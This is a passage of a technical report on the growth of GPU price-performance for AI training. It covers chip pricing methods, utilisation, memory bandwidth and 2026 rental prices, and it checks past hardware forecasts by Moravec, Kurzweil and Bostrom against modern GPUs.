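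- In 2023, Epoch AI used launch prices where it could, and otherwise Google's cloud rental prices on one day in July 2023, less an assumed 40% profit margin.
- Its 2026 estimate takes reported transactions, executives' statements and order values, and the geometric mean where it has only a range.

If price estimates are wrong by the same proportion for every chip, the level of price-performance changes but its growth rate does not. An error at one end of the series does change the growth rate, and more so in a short series. Suppose the newest chips cost 20% less than estimated, so that a dollar buys 1.25 times as much performance at the end of the series. Over 18 years, the correction raises annual growth of 41% by nearly two percentage points. Over three years, the length of Epoch's 2026 series, it raises annual growth of 49% by about 11 points. Inflation matters less. Epoch's 2026 estimate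 rises from 45% to 49% a year when it is converted from current to constant dollars. Del Sozzo and colleagues' 41% is in current dollars, so it would be a little higher in constant dollars.

### Which chips count

AI Impacts found the lowest prices per FLOP/s in gaming cards. The best launch price in FP32 was $0.03 per billion FLOP/s, for a card released in 2017, and no later card had beaten it by early 2020. AI developers can't necessarily use that card, however. Epoch AI points out that some chips with good price-performance are too unreliable for industrial clusters, or have links to other chips that are too slow.

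Including laptop and desktop GPUs also slows the trend. Martin Baily, David Byrne and two colleagues took prices and FP32 speeds from TechPowerUp, a database that covers laptop, desktop and data-centre GPUs and leaves out tensor cores. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Baily's team found that speed grew 23% a year while prices fell 1%, so speed per dollar grew about 24% a year, compared with 31% for data-centre chips in the same format.

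In Epoch AI's 2022 study, price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs that AI researchers used and every 2.46 years for GPUs in general. Epoch was reluctant to attribute the difference to faster hardware progress. The older GPUs in the machine-learning group were average value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best, so part of the trend may come from laboratories spending more on good GPUs. That effect would end once they were all buying the best ones. Epoch estimated an overall doubling time of about 2.5 years and considered anything below two or above three years implausible.

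The estimates for the smaller groups are also uncertain. The interval for the doubling time of the 26 machine-learning GPUs ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years, which includes the estimate for all GPUs. For the 91 GPUs with FP16 data it ran from 1.69 to 3.62 years, so FP16 didn't differ measurably from FP32. Epoch thought that AI Impacts had found a much faster FP16 trend because it used only nine data points, all from record-setting cards. Only the best-value group differed significantly from the rest, improving more slowly with a doubling time of 2.95 years.

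### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

A list of chips gives a card that sold a few thousand units the same weight as one that sold millions. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate avoids this by weighting each chip by sales:

performance per dollar in a quarter = sum of (TPP × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

The series covers 24 chips over 12 quarters. It rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second per dollar at the start of 2023 to about 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. The table gives the average for selected quarters, calculated from Epoch's figures for spending and value by chip. A score of 1 is the value of an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000.

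| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Share of spending on GB200 and GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Price-performance grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to H100s, and then roughly doubled each year on average as Blackwell chips took over. The H100 became somewhat better value over the period because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while other prices rose. A smaller part of the jump came from the end of sales of Nvidia's H20, not from better technology. The H20, a slower chip designed to satisfy US export rules, had about a third of the H100's price-performance and made up about a tenth of spending in late 2024, but its sales had ended by the last quarter of 2025. Without the H20, the gain from mid-2024 to the end of 2025 is 2.2-fold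 instead of 2.4-fold.

The GB300's FP4 speed affects the estimate more. At its FP16 and FP8 TPP of 40,000, the GB300 would score about 1.55 on this scale, less than the 1.76 of the older and cheaper GB200. Refitting the 12 quarters with the lower GB300 score cuts the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year, a doubling time of about two years. The estimate from purchases then agrees with the FP16 trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues found over 18 years. The higher rate applies to buyers who run trained models in FP4, but the lower one is the better guide for training in FP8 or BF16.

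The confidence interval probably understates the uncertainty about the long-run trend. It comes from resampling 12 quarterly averages, which cover little more than one change of chip generation, from the H100 to Blackwell. The same method would find almost no progress using only the data up to mid-2024, and price-performance doubling every year using only the data after that.

The average is also well below the best value available. Google's TPU v6e scored 5.9 in the last quarter of 2025, though that is partly because Epoch prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia chip prices include Nvidia's profit.

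### Moore's law and Huang's law

GPU price-performance has kept pace with a two-year Moore's law when measured in FP16 on data-centre chips, but has fallen short of it in FP32. Over 12 years, the FP32 gain is less than half of what doubling every two years would have given. In 2022, Epoch judged a two-year doubling time too aggressive. That was reasonable for FP32, the format it measured, but training was already moving to formats in which hardware did better.

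Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP16 speed of Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU grew 69% a year, slightly less than the growth in the performance of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. But higher GPU prices have offset part of that gain for buyers, whereas the price-performance of CPUs in the 1990s rose nearly as fast as their performance.

Huang's law describes growth in chip speed, and it is much too fast as a rule for price-performance. A 25-fold gain in five years is a doubling every 1.08 years, which would compound to about 2,300-fold over 12 years. The version Huang presented in 2024 is faster still. It shows a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion FLOP/s on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200, or a doubling every 0.8 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this comparison mixes precisions, using FP16 for the P100 and FP4 with sparsity for the B200,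 and that chipmakers cannot keep reducing the number of bits.

Their objection accounts for a factor of about nine. In dense FP16, the B200 does 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, 118 times as many as the P100. That is a doubling every 1.2 years, close to Huang's original claim for speed. But the B200 also costs 5.2 times as much, based on the $40,000 price given in *To Store or To Regenerate?* and about $7,700 for a P100 in 2025 dollars. After both adjustments, the thousandfold gain in speed becomes a gain of about 23-fold in FP16 speed per dollar, or one doubling every 1.8 years.

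## How far do peak speed and list price misstate the cost of training?

The growth rates so far are based on peak speeds and the price of a bare chip. Large training runs reach a third to a half of peak speed, and the chip is only part of the owner's cost. At peak speed, and counting only the chip's price, an Nvidia H100 bought for $26,000 does about 5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar over four years. Correcting for actual speed and the owner's other costs lowers this to about 10^18, and a developer renting at 2026 prices gets roughly half of that. These corrections mostly affect the level of price-performance rather than its long-run growth rate, though slow progress in memory could slow that growth too. In 2026, a chip shortage raised the cost per FLOP for renters.

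### Waiting for data

A data-centre GPU has little memory on the chip, so it keeps most of a model's weights in separate memory chips and must copy them across before it can do arithmetic on them. In 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee named the limit that such copying puts on speed the "memory wall". In their argument, as retold in *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a program finds 80% of its data on the chip and fetches the other 20% from main memory. If a fetch takes more than five clock cycles, memory alone sets the program's speed, and faster arithmetic does not help.

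Whether a calculation hits the wall depends on how many FLOP it does for each byte it moves:

speed reached = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte)

The H100 has a peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, and its memory supplies 3.35 trillion bytes per second, according to the cloud provider Spheron. It therefore has to do about 295 FLOP per byte to reach that peak. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ FLOP and moves 3n² numbers of two bytes each, which is n/3 FLOP per byte if the chip can hold the matrices while it works on them. The H100 can run at full speed on matrices 900 numbers wide, but at only about a third of that speed on matrices 300 wide. Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes only about one FLOP per byte, so the chip runs at 0.3% of its peak.

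Training processes many tokens at once, so it multiplies large matrices together. A model that writes text for one user produces one token at a time, so it multiplies each matrix by a single vector. Gholami and colleagues timed both patterns on an Intel server CPU, using two language models of similar size that needed a similar number of FLOP. The model that generated text one token at a time took much longer.

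Chips' arithmetic speed has grown faster than their memory bandwidth for decades. Gholami and colleagues estimate that over 20 years the peak speed of server chips rose 60,000-fold, while memory bandwidth rose 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 30-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues found the same pattern in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, where FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years and the size and bandwidth of off-chip memory doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. The gap remained even though Nvidia switched in 2016 to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory with a very wide connection to the processor, which more than doubled the best bandwidth of the previous generation. The P100, the first Nvidia GPU with HBM, had to perform about 26 FLOP per byte moved to or from memory to run at peak speed, a tenth of what the H100 requires.

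Training normally stores the intermediate results of every layer, but a program can save memory by discarding some and recomputing them later. Gholami and colleagues report that this can cut memory use up to fivefold while adding 20% more arithmetic. The extra arithmetic keeps the chip busy but doesn't train the model any further.

A large model must also be split across thousands of chips that exchange results at every step. The H100's fastest link to its neighbours carries 900 billion bytes per second, about a quarter of its memory bandwidth, and links between servers are slower. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a research agenda for AI hardware, describes communication and coordination between chips as the main constraint when a model runs on many of them.

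### What training runs achieve

Meta reported using 38 to 43% of the H100's peak FP16 speed when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 8,000 to 16,000 chips in 2024. These percentages exclude time lost to interruptions.

DeepSeek's technical report allows a similar estimate for DeepSeek-V3. Each trillion tokens of training took 180,000 hours on H800 chips, and about 37 billion of the model's weights are active for any one token. At six FLOP per active weight per token, each chip did

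6 × 37 billion × 1 trillion / (180,000 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 340 trillion FLOP/s

This is 35% of the chip's FP16 peak, close to Meta's result, but only 17% of its FP8 peak, although DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in FP8. The calculation leaves out the attention products, so the true figures are somewhat higher. The H800 also has slower links than the H100, because Nvidia designed it to satisfy US export rules. Even so, the run suggests that halving the number of bits less than doubles actual speed, although it doubles peak speed.

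### Four prices for one chip

A launch price is what the maker or its dealers ask when a chip goes on sale. Most long-run studies use it because it is the easiest to find. A transaction price is what a buyer pays, which varies with the size of the order, the date and the country. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports an extreme case, in which a rack of B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 internationally sold for $2.8 million in China, where US export controls bar its sale.

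A rental price covers the chip, its server, electricity, the building and the owner's profit, and it varies even more. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s offered at $1.38 to $12.29 an hour, with Google Cloud's list price at about $11.06. List prices are a poor guide to what large customers pay. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis says that most rentals run for six months or more under privately negotiated contracts, and that advertised prices often change only after contract prices have moved. In mid-October 2026, an index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

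The fourth price is procurement cost, which Epoch AI uses for the chips that manufacturing partners make for Google and Amazon. Its prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's profit. The Business Times' *Nvidia customers face AI server price hikes of more than 15%* puts Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, at 75%. If that average applies to each chip, Nvidia's production cost is a quarter of the price, and its chips would offer four times the performance per dollar when measured at cost.

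| Chip | Performance per dollar, as Epoch prices it (H100 = 1) | With Nvidia's chips at production cost |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| GB200 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GB300 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| GB300, without its extra speed in FP4 | 1.55 | 6.2 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | 5.9 |

At the prices Epoch uses, the TPU v6e does 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as the GB300. At production cost, the GB300 is roughly level with it or ahead. Google's apparent lead therefore comes mostly from not paying Nvidia's margin, and the comparison is weak evidence about which company designs better chips. The conversion is rough, because 75% is Nvidia's average margin over everything it sells, and Google's procurement cost includes its partner's profit but not its own spending on design.

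A forecast of what Google can afford to train should use procurement cost, because Google does keep the saving, but a forecast for a start-up should use rental prices. Average performance per dollar across all buyers mixes procurement costs with rental prices, so it rises when in-house chips gain market share, even if no chip improves. In late 2025 the TPU v6e and Trainium2 accounted for 5% of the spending Epoch tracks and raised the average by about 7%.

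### Prices in 2026

Before 2026, renting a given chip got cheaper as better ones appeared. IntuitionLabs, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that H100 rental prices fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, about a third a year. But the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. It attributes the rise to demand from coding agents, image and video generation, and the customers of openly available models.

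Rising memory prices made the shortage worse. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of server memory were heading for four and five times their level of a year earlier. Server manufacturers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies responded by delaying or abandoning new data centres, which left fewer chips to rent. The high-bandwidth memory inside an AI accelerator accounts for 30 to 40% of the cost of building it, up from under 20% two generations earlier, according to figures IntuitionLabs collected.

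Purchase prices then rose too. In August 2026 The Business Times carried a Bloomberg report that some of Nvidia's biggest customers would pay over 15% more in many cases for servers shipped from early 2027, including those with its newest Vera Rubin chips. FP16 speed per dollar has grown 41% a year over the long run, so a 15% price rise cancels about five months of progress. Used hardware also gained value. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a Chinese report that, more than a year after it was bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025, an H200 system was worth 3 million yuan.

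How much rents have risen depends heavily on the index. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, cited data from the price-tracking firm Ornn in which B200 rents rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. The Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports that another tracker, Silicon Data, put the same chip at just under $5 in January and at $5.50 to $5.80 in August. By autumn, rents in Ornn's data had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

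Comparing chips using one company's prices avoids the differences between indexes. The cloud provider Nebius raised its list prices on 1 October 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives the old and new rates. The table converts these rates into peak FP16 operations per dollar.

| Chip | Peak, trillion FLOP/s | Price per hour | FLOP per dollar before | FLOP per dollar after |
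|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | $3.85 → $4.50 | 9.3 × 10^17 | 7.9 × 10^17 |
| B200 | 2,250 | $7.15 → $8.50 | 11.3 × 10^17 | 9.5 × 10^17 |
| B300 | 2,250 | $7.85 → $9.50 | 10.3 × 10^17 | 8.5 × 10^17 |

The increase cut FLOP per dollar by 14 to 17% and left the B300 only 8% better value than the H100, a design three years older. The B300 also has much faster FP4 and over three times the memory, but a customer training in FP16 gained little by switching to it. When every chip is scarce, owners of the best ones can charge for nearly all of the extra speed, so rents reflect demand more than hardware progress.

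The shortage showed signs of easing at the end of November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. SpaceX, which rents out chips to other AI companies, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis note cited in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* by Sen. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* quotes analysts at New Street Research, who thought SpaceX was only giving small customers the rates large ones already had.

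SemiAnalysis also found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, according to TradingCenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that prices were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and were rising for large blocks with fast networks. Musk has chips to rent out, so he has an interest in this claim, but the distinction matters for training because a cluster that costs 10% less per hour saves almost nothing if its slower network makes the job take 11% longer.

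Renting the same chip therefore cost more per FLOP in late 2026 than a year earlier. B300s rented for $10.85 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), still above Nebius's list price before its October increase. It is less clear whether buyers also paid more per FLOP, because Epoch's trend from chip purchases stops at the end of 2025.

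### One H100, worked through

Epoch puts the H100's 2025 price at $26,000. At about 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16, four years of continuous use, or 126 million seconds, gives

10^15 × 126 million / 26,000 ≈ 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar

At a utilisation of a third to a half, this becomes 1.6 to 2.4 × 10^18. The upper end is slightly better than Meta achieved, and the whole range assumes that the chip is almost never idle. *GATE* (2025), Epoch's economic model of automation, starts from a $30,000 H100 and gets about 10^18 FLOP per dollar for each year of use, before allowing for utilisation. It mentions but does not price the cooling, power equipment, fast networks and staff that large clusters also need.

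Round numbers show how much these could add. The server and network costs, the electricity price and the building costs below are illustrative assumptions:

- **Server and network:** half the price of the chip, or $13,000.
- **Electricity:** SemiAnalysis equates a 50-megawatt site with about 24,000 GB300s, or 2.1 kilowatts each, nearly double the 1.1 kilowatts that Del Sozzo and colleagues list for the closely related B300. The same ratio turns the H100's 700 watts into 1.3 kilowatts. Over four years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $3,600.
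- **Building:** at $10 million per megawatt, the chip's share is $13,000. If the building lasts 15 years, four of them cost about $3,500.

The total is about $46,000, or $1.32 per hour over the four years, compared with $0.74 for the chip alone. This leaves out interest, staff and repairs. The lowest one-year contract price SemiAnalysis recorded, $1.70 per hour, is $0.38 higher, as expected if owners cover those costs and make a profit.

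| What the developer pays for | Cost per hour | FLOP per dollar at one-third utilisation | At one-half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | $0.74 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| Chip, server, network, electricity, building | $1.32 | 0.9 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| One-year rental, October 2025 | $1.70 | 0.7 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| One-year rental, March 2026 | $2.35 | 0.5 × 10^18 | 0.8 × 10^18 |
| Transaction index, October 2026 | $2.74 | 0.4 × 10^18 | 0.7 × 10^18 |
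| Google Cloud list price, 2026 | $11.06 | 0.11 × 10^18 | 0.16 × 10^18 |

A GPU may stay useful for longer than four years. Ornn argues in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that demand for openly available models keeps older GPUs useful for longer than owners usually assume. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, a few through 2028. Spreading the same costs over six years would reduce the hourly cost from $1.32 to about $0.95. That saving depends on demand staying high, because when newer chips are plentiful, an old one may not be worth its electricity.

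### Do the corrections change the trend?

Using the full cost and realistic utilisation instead of the bare chip's price and peak speed divides FLOP per dollar by 3.5 to 5. At a two-year doubling time, that is about four years of progress, so a forecaster who ignores it will expect a given amount of compute to become affordable about four years too early. The growth rate is unaffected if the factor stays the same.

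Memory is the most likely reason for it to change. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8% a year, against 41% for FP16 speed. Suppose a training program spends 20% of its time waiting for memory and the rest on arithmetic. After five years at those rates, a dollar buys 5.6 times as much arithmetic but only 1.5 times as much bandwidth, so the program's gain is

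1 / (0.8/5.6 + 0.2/1.5) ≈ 3.6

This is 29% a year instead of 41%, and the program now spends about half its time waiting. Engineers have so far avoided much of this slowdown by rearranging the work. AlexNet in 2012 ran at roughly 40% of the speed its cards could reach on pure matrix multiplication, and 12 years later Meta got about 40% of peak on chips with far less bandwidth per FLOP. These two runs give no sign of a collapse in FP16 utilisation, though they don't prove that utilisation held steady in between. The DeepSeek estimate gives more reason to doubt trends that count each chip at its lowest precision.

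Nvidia's margin could also shift prices without any change in technology. If it fell from 75% to 50% while production costs stayed the same, prices would halve, giving buyers a one-time gain equal to about two years of progress. The 2026 shortage raised rents, so a trend line fitted to that year alone would misleadingly suggest that computing was becoming permanently more expensive.

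## Did forecasts built on CPU trends underestimate today's hardware?

Some forecasts underestimated today's hardware, but the most famous ones overestimated it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expected the rapid progress of the 1990s to keep accelerating, forecast about 50 to 400 times as much computing per dollar for 2020 as a leading consumer GPU delivered in 2022. A projection from post-2005 CPU price-performance is about 14 times too low for the same card in FP32, and over 100 times too low in FP8. Moravec's 1998 forecast, which assumed slower growth than he was seeing at the time, came close. The comparisons below use peak speeds and bare-chip prices, which slightly favors the chips because most of the forecasters priced whole computers.

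### What each forecaster extended

Moravec wanted to know when a cheap computer would match the brain. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) restates the basis of his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Robot vision programs needed about a billion calculations per second to do what the human retina does, and he scaled that figure up to ten trillion for the whole brain. He observed that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every 20 years for most of the twentieth century, or doubled every two years.

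In the book he forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls the second forecast as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, which fits his arithmetic better. By his later figure, one MIPS cost $1,000 in 1990. At that price $10,000 bought ten MIPS, which would grow to ten trillion operations per second by 2030 after 20 two-year doublings. A $1,000 machine would reach that speed in about 2037.

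In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) set a higher target and found a faster trend than he had ten years earlier. He estimated the retina's computing power at 1,000 MIPS (a million detections of edges and motion, at 100 instructions each, ten times per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated its computing power at 100 million MIPS. He plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900 and found that it doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. He concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

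Moravec's 2030 date is more cautious than his trend of annual doubling. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) says personal computers passed 100 MIPS in 1997, which left them a factor of a million, or 20 doublings, short of 100 million MIPS. Annual doubling would have closed that gap by 2017. Closing it by 2030 allows about 20 months per doubling, or slightly less after accounting for the few thousand dollars those computers cost.

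Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, projected the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer forward from 1.5 trillion operations per second in December 1997, assuming it would double every 12 to 18 months. He took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as his lower estimate of the brain's computing power. For the upper estimate, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, then rounded the result of 2.5 × 10^17 to 10^17. On these assumptions, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 15 years. In a later article, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he assumed a doubling time of two years and still expected supercomputers to reach the upper figure before 2019.

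Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, predicts that a $1,000 computer will match the brain around 2020. In *The Singularity*, published by Edge, he puts the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By 2005 he had settled on 10^16. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, predicts that this speed will cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037.

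Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap is the only one of these forecasts stated in FLOP/s. According to AI Impacts, they measured speed with LINPACK, a test program that solves systems of equations. Grace (2015) lists the years in which they expected a $1 million machine to be able to simulate a brain at several levels of detail. The least detailed simulation needs 10^18 FLOP/s, which they expected $1 million to buy in 2042 if the price trend for ordinary computers continued, or in 2019 if the trend for supercomputers did.

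| Forecast | Record extended | Doubling time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | calculation speed per dollar | 2 years | 10^13 operations/s for $1,000 by 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | MIPS per $1,000, 1900–1997 | about 1.7 years, from his date | 10^14 instructions/s for $1,000 before 2030 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | fastest supercomputer | 1 to 1.5 years | 10^17 operations/s in one machine by 2015–2024 |
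| Kurzweil, 1999 | calculations/s per $1,000 | about 1 year, and shortening | 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 around 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | same | same | 10^16 for $1,000 around 2023 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | ordinary computers | about 1.9 years, from their dates | 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 million in 2042 |
| Same | supercomputers | about 1.1 years, from their dates | 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 million in 2019 |

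### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Kurzweil saw his trend as spanning successive computing technologies, not just CPUs. In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) describes plotting 49 well-known computing devices from the previous century, which belonged to five technologies, or "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Progress continued through each change of technology, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to take over from flat chips.

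He also thought the pace was quickening. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he says speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, a constant doubling time makes a straight line and a shrinking one makes a line that bends upwards. Growth of this kind is called double-exponential, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, this equation reproduces the dates in his 2005 appendix:

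log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For 2023, 3.4^1.23 is about 4.5, and 6 × 4.5 − 11 = 16, so the equation gives an S of 10^16. For 2037, it gives 10^21 per $1,000, or 10^16 for one cent. The equation's doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2023.

His 1999 forecast depended more on the acceleration he assumed than on the growth he had already seen. In the *Scientific American* article, he says that a $1,000 computer was gaining one more MIPS every day. If speed was doubling every year, a gain of 365 MIPS over a year means that $1,000 bought about 365 MIPS at the start of it. If each instruction counts as one calculation, 21 more annual doublings would have given 8 × 10^14 calculations per second in 2020, and his forecast was 26 times that.

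Kurzweil was still using a faster rate in 2009. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he says that computation per dollar had grown a billionfold since he was a student and would do so again in 25 years. That forecast implies a doubling every ten months, or a gain of about 48,000-fold by 2022. Epoch AI found that GPU price-performance in FP32 doubled every 2.46 years, which gives a gain of about 39-fold over the same period, and FP8 tensor cores multiply that by about eight.

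### Instructions and floating-point operations

Moravec's forecast is in MIPS, while chipmakers quote FLOP/s. Grace converts one to the other with a formula from Sandberg and Bostrom, in which MFLOP/s means millions of FLOP per second:

MFLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

By this formula, 100 million MIPS is about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

The formula describes general-purpose computers and does not work for GPUs. Each of the 30 processors in Nvidia's GTX 280 starts a new instruction every four clock cycles at 1.3 GHz, so the card runs about 9,750 MIPS. The formula converts that to 8 billion FLOP/s, but the card's actual peak is at least 311 billion, 38 times as much, because each instruction does arithmetic on 32 numbers.

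Moravec rated a machine with specialised chips by the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate it. By that standard he rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS when playing chess, although its general-purpose processors managed only about 1,000 MIPS. An ordinary 1990s processor needed at least one instruction per FLOP, and usually more, to fetch the numbers and keep count of the steps. By Moravec's standard, a GPU doing 10^14 FLOP/s of matrix multiplication therefore rates at least 100 million MIPS, which puts his target between 3 × 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s.

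### The forecasts against two GPUs

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, went on sale in 2022 for $1,600. The H100, a data-centre chip from the same period, cost about $30,000 in 2023. The table shows peak speeds per $1,000 for both, and for the newer GB300, which costs about $42,000.

| Chip | FP32, ordinary units | FP16, tensor cores | FP8, tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 4.1 × 10^14 |
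| H100 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 6.6 × 10^13 |
| GB300 | 1.9 × 10^12 | 6.0 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^14 |

The next table divides these speeds by the forecasts. A value of 5 means the chip did five times as much per dollar as forecast, and 1/390 means the forecast was 390 times too high. For Sandberg and Bostrom, the table uses the late-2022 value on the line through their dates.

| Forecast per $1,000 | RTX 4090, FP32 | RTX 4090, FP8 | H100, FP32 | H100, FP8 |
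|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1988: 10^13 by 2030 | 5 | 41 | 1/4.5 | 6.6 |
| Moravec 1998: 10^14 before 2030 | 1/1.9 | 4.1 | 1/45 | 1/1.5 |
| Kurzweil 1999: 2 × 10^16 around 2020 | 1/390 | 1/48 | 1/9,000 | 1/300 |
| Kurzweil 2005: 10^16 around 2023 | 1/190 | 1/24 | 1/4,500 | 1/150 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, ordinary computers: 10^12 | 50 | 400 | 2.2 | 64 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, supercomputers: 1.2 × 10^16 | 1/220 | 1/28 | 1/5,200 | 1/180 |

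Adjusting for inflation makes little difference. It would improve the chips' price-performance by less than one doubling, because $1,000 in 1998 had the same buying power as about $1,800 in 2022.

Moravec's forecasts did best, with a gaming card passing his 1988 target eight years early. The supercomputer half of that forecast also came true early. His 2004 account mentions a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that cost about $6 million and ran at over ten trillion operations per second. His 1998 target is harder to judge because the RTX 4090 reaches it in FP16 but falls just short in FP32. If the lower figure of 3 × 10^13 is used as the target, the card passes it in FP32 too.

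Kurzweil's figure for 2020 is hundreds of times too high in FP32. He assumed that doubling times would keep shrinking, which made his forecast 26 times higher than annual doubling would have. The remaining factor of 15 came from assuming that annual doubling would last. If FP32 price-performance keeps doubling every 2.46 years from the RTX 4090, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s in about 2044. In FP8, with a two-year doubling time, $1,000 would buy that much in about 2034.

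Even if Nvidia sold the H100 at production cost, Kurzweil's 2005 figure would still be 38 times too high. The chip would offer about four times as much computing per dollar, or 2.6 × 10^14 FP8 operations per second per $1,000.

Bostrom's forecast range includes the actual outcome only because it is wide. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 260 trillion operations per second in October 2005, passing his lower estimate for the brain within the period he gave. But the record for the fastest machine rises partly because governments buy bigger machines, and in a postscript from 2000 Bostrom wrote that the relevant measure was what a fixed sum, such as $100 million, would buy. His paper mentions a $94 million machine that would do 3 trillion operations per second. The same sum spent on RTX 4090 cards in 2022 would have bought 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s in FP32. Starting from 3 trillion, a projection that doubles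 every 18 months for 25 years is about 16 times too low, and one that doubles every 12 months is about 21 times too high. Including the cost of servers and a network would bring the 2022 figure closer to the 18-month projection.

An earlier check also found Moravec's curve on track, but the evidence was weaker than it looked. Grace read 2.3 million MIPS per $1,000 off his chart for 2015, converted that to about $1 per billion FLOP/s, and compared it with AI Impacts' estimate of $3 for hardware at the time. In AI Impacts' later price series, a graphics card released in 2017 cost $0.03 per billion FLOP/s. Prices did not fall a hundredfold in two years, so the $3 estimate was not the price of peak FP32 speed on the cheapest GPUs. By that measure, hardware was well ahead of Moravec's curve.

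### Putting GPUs on Kurzweil's chart

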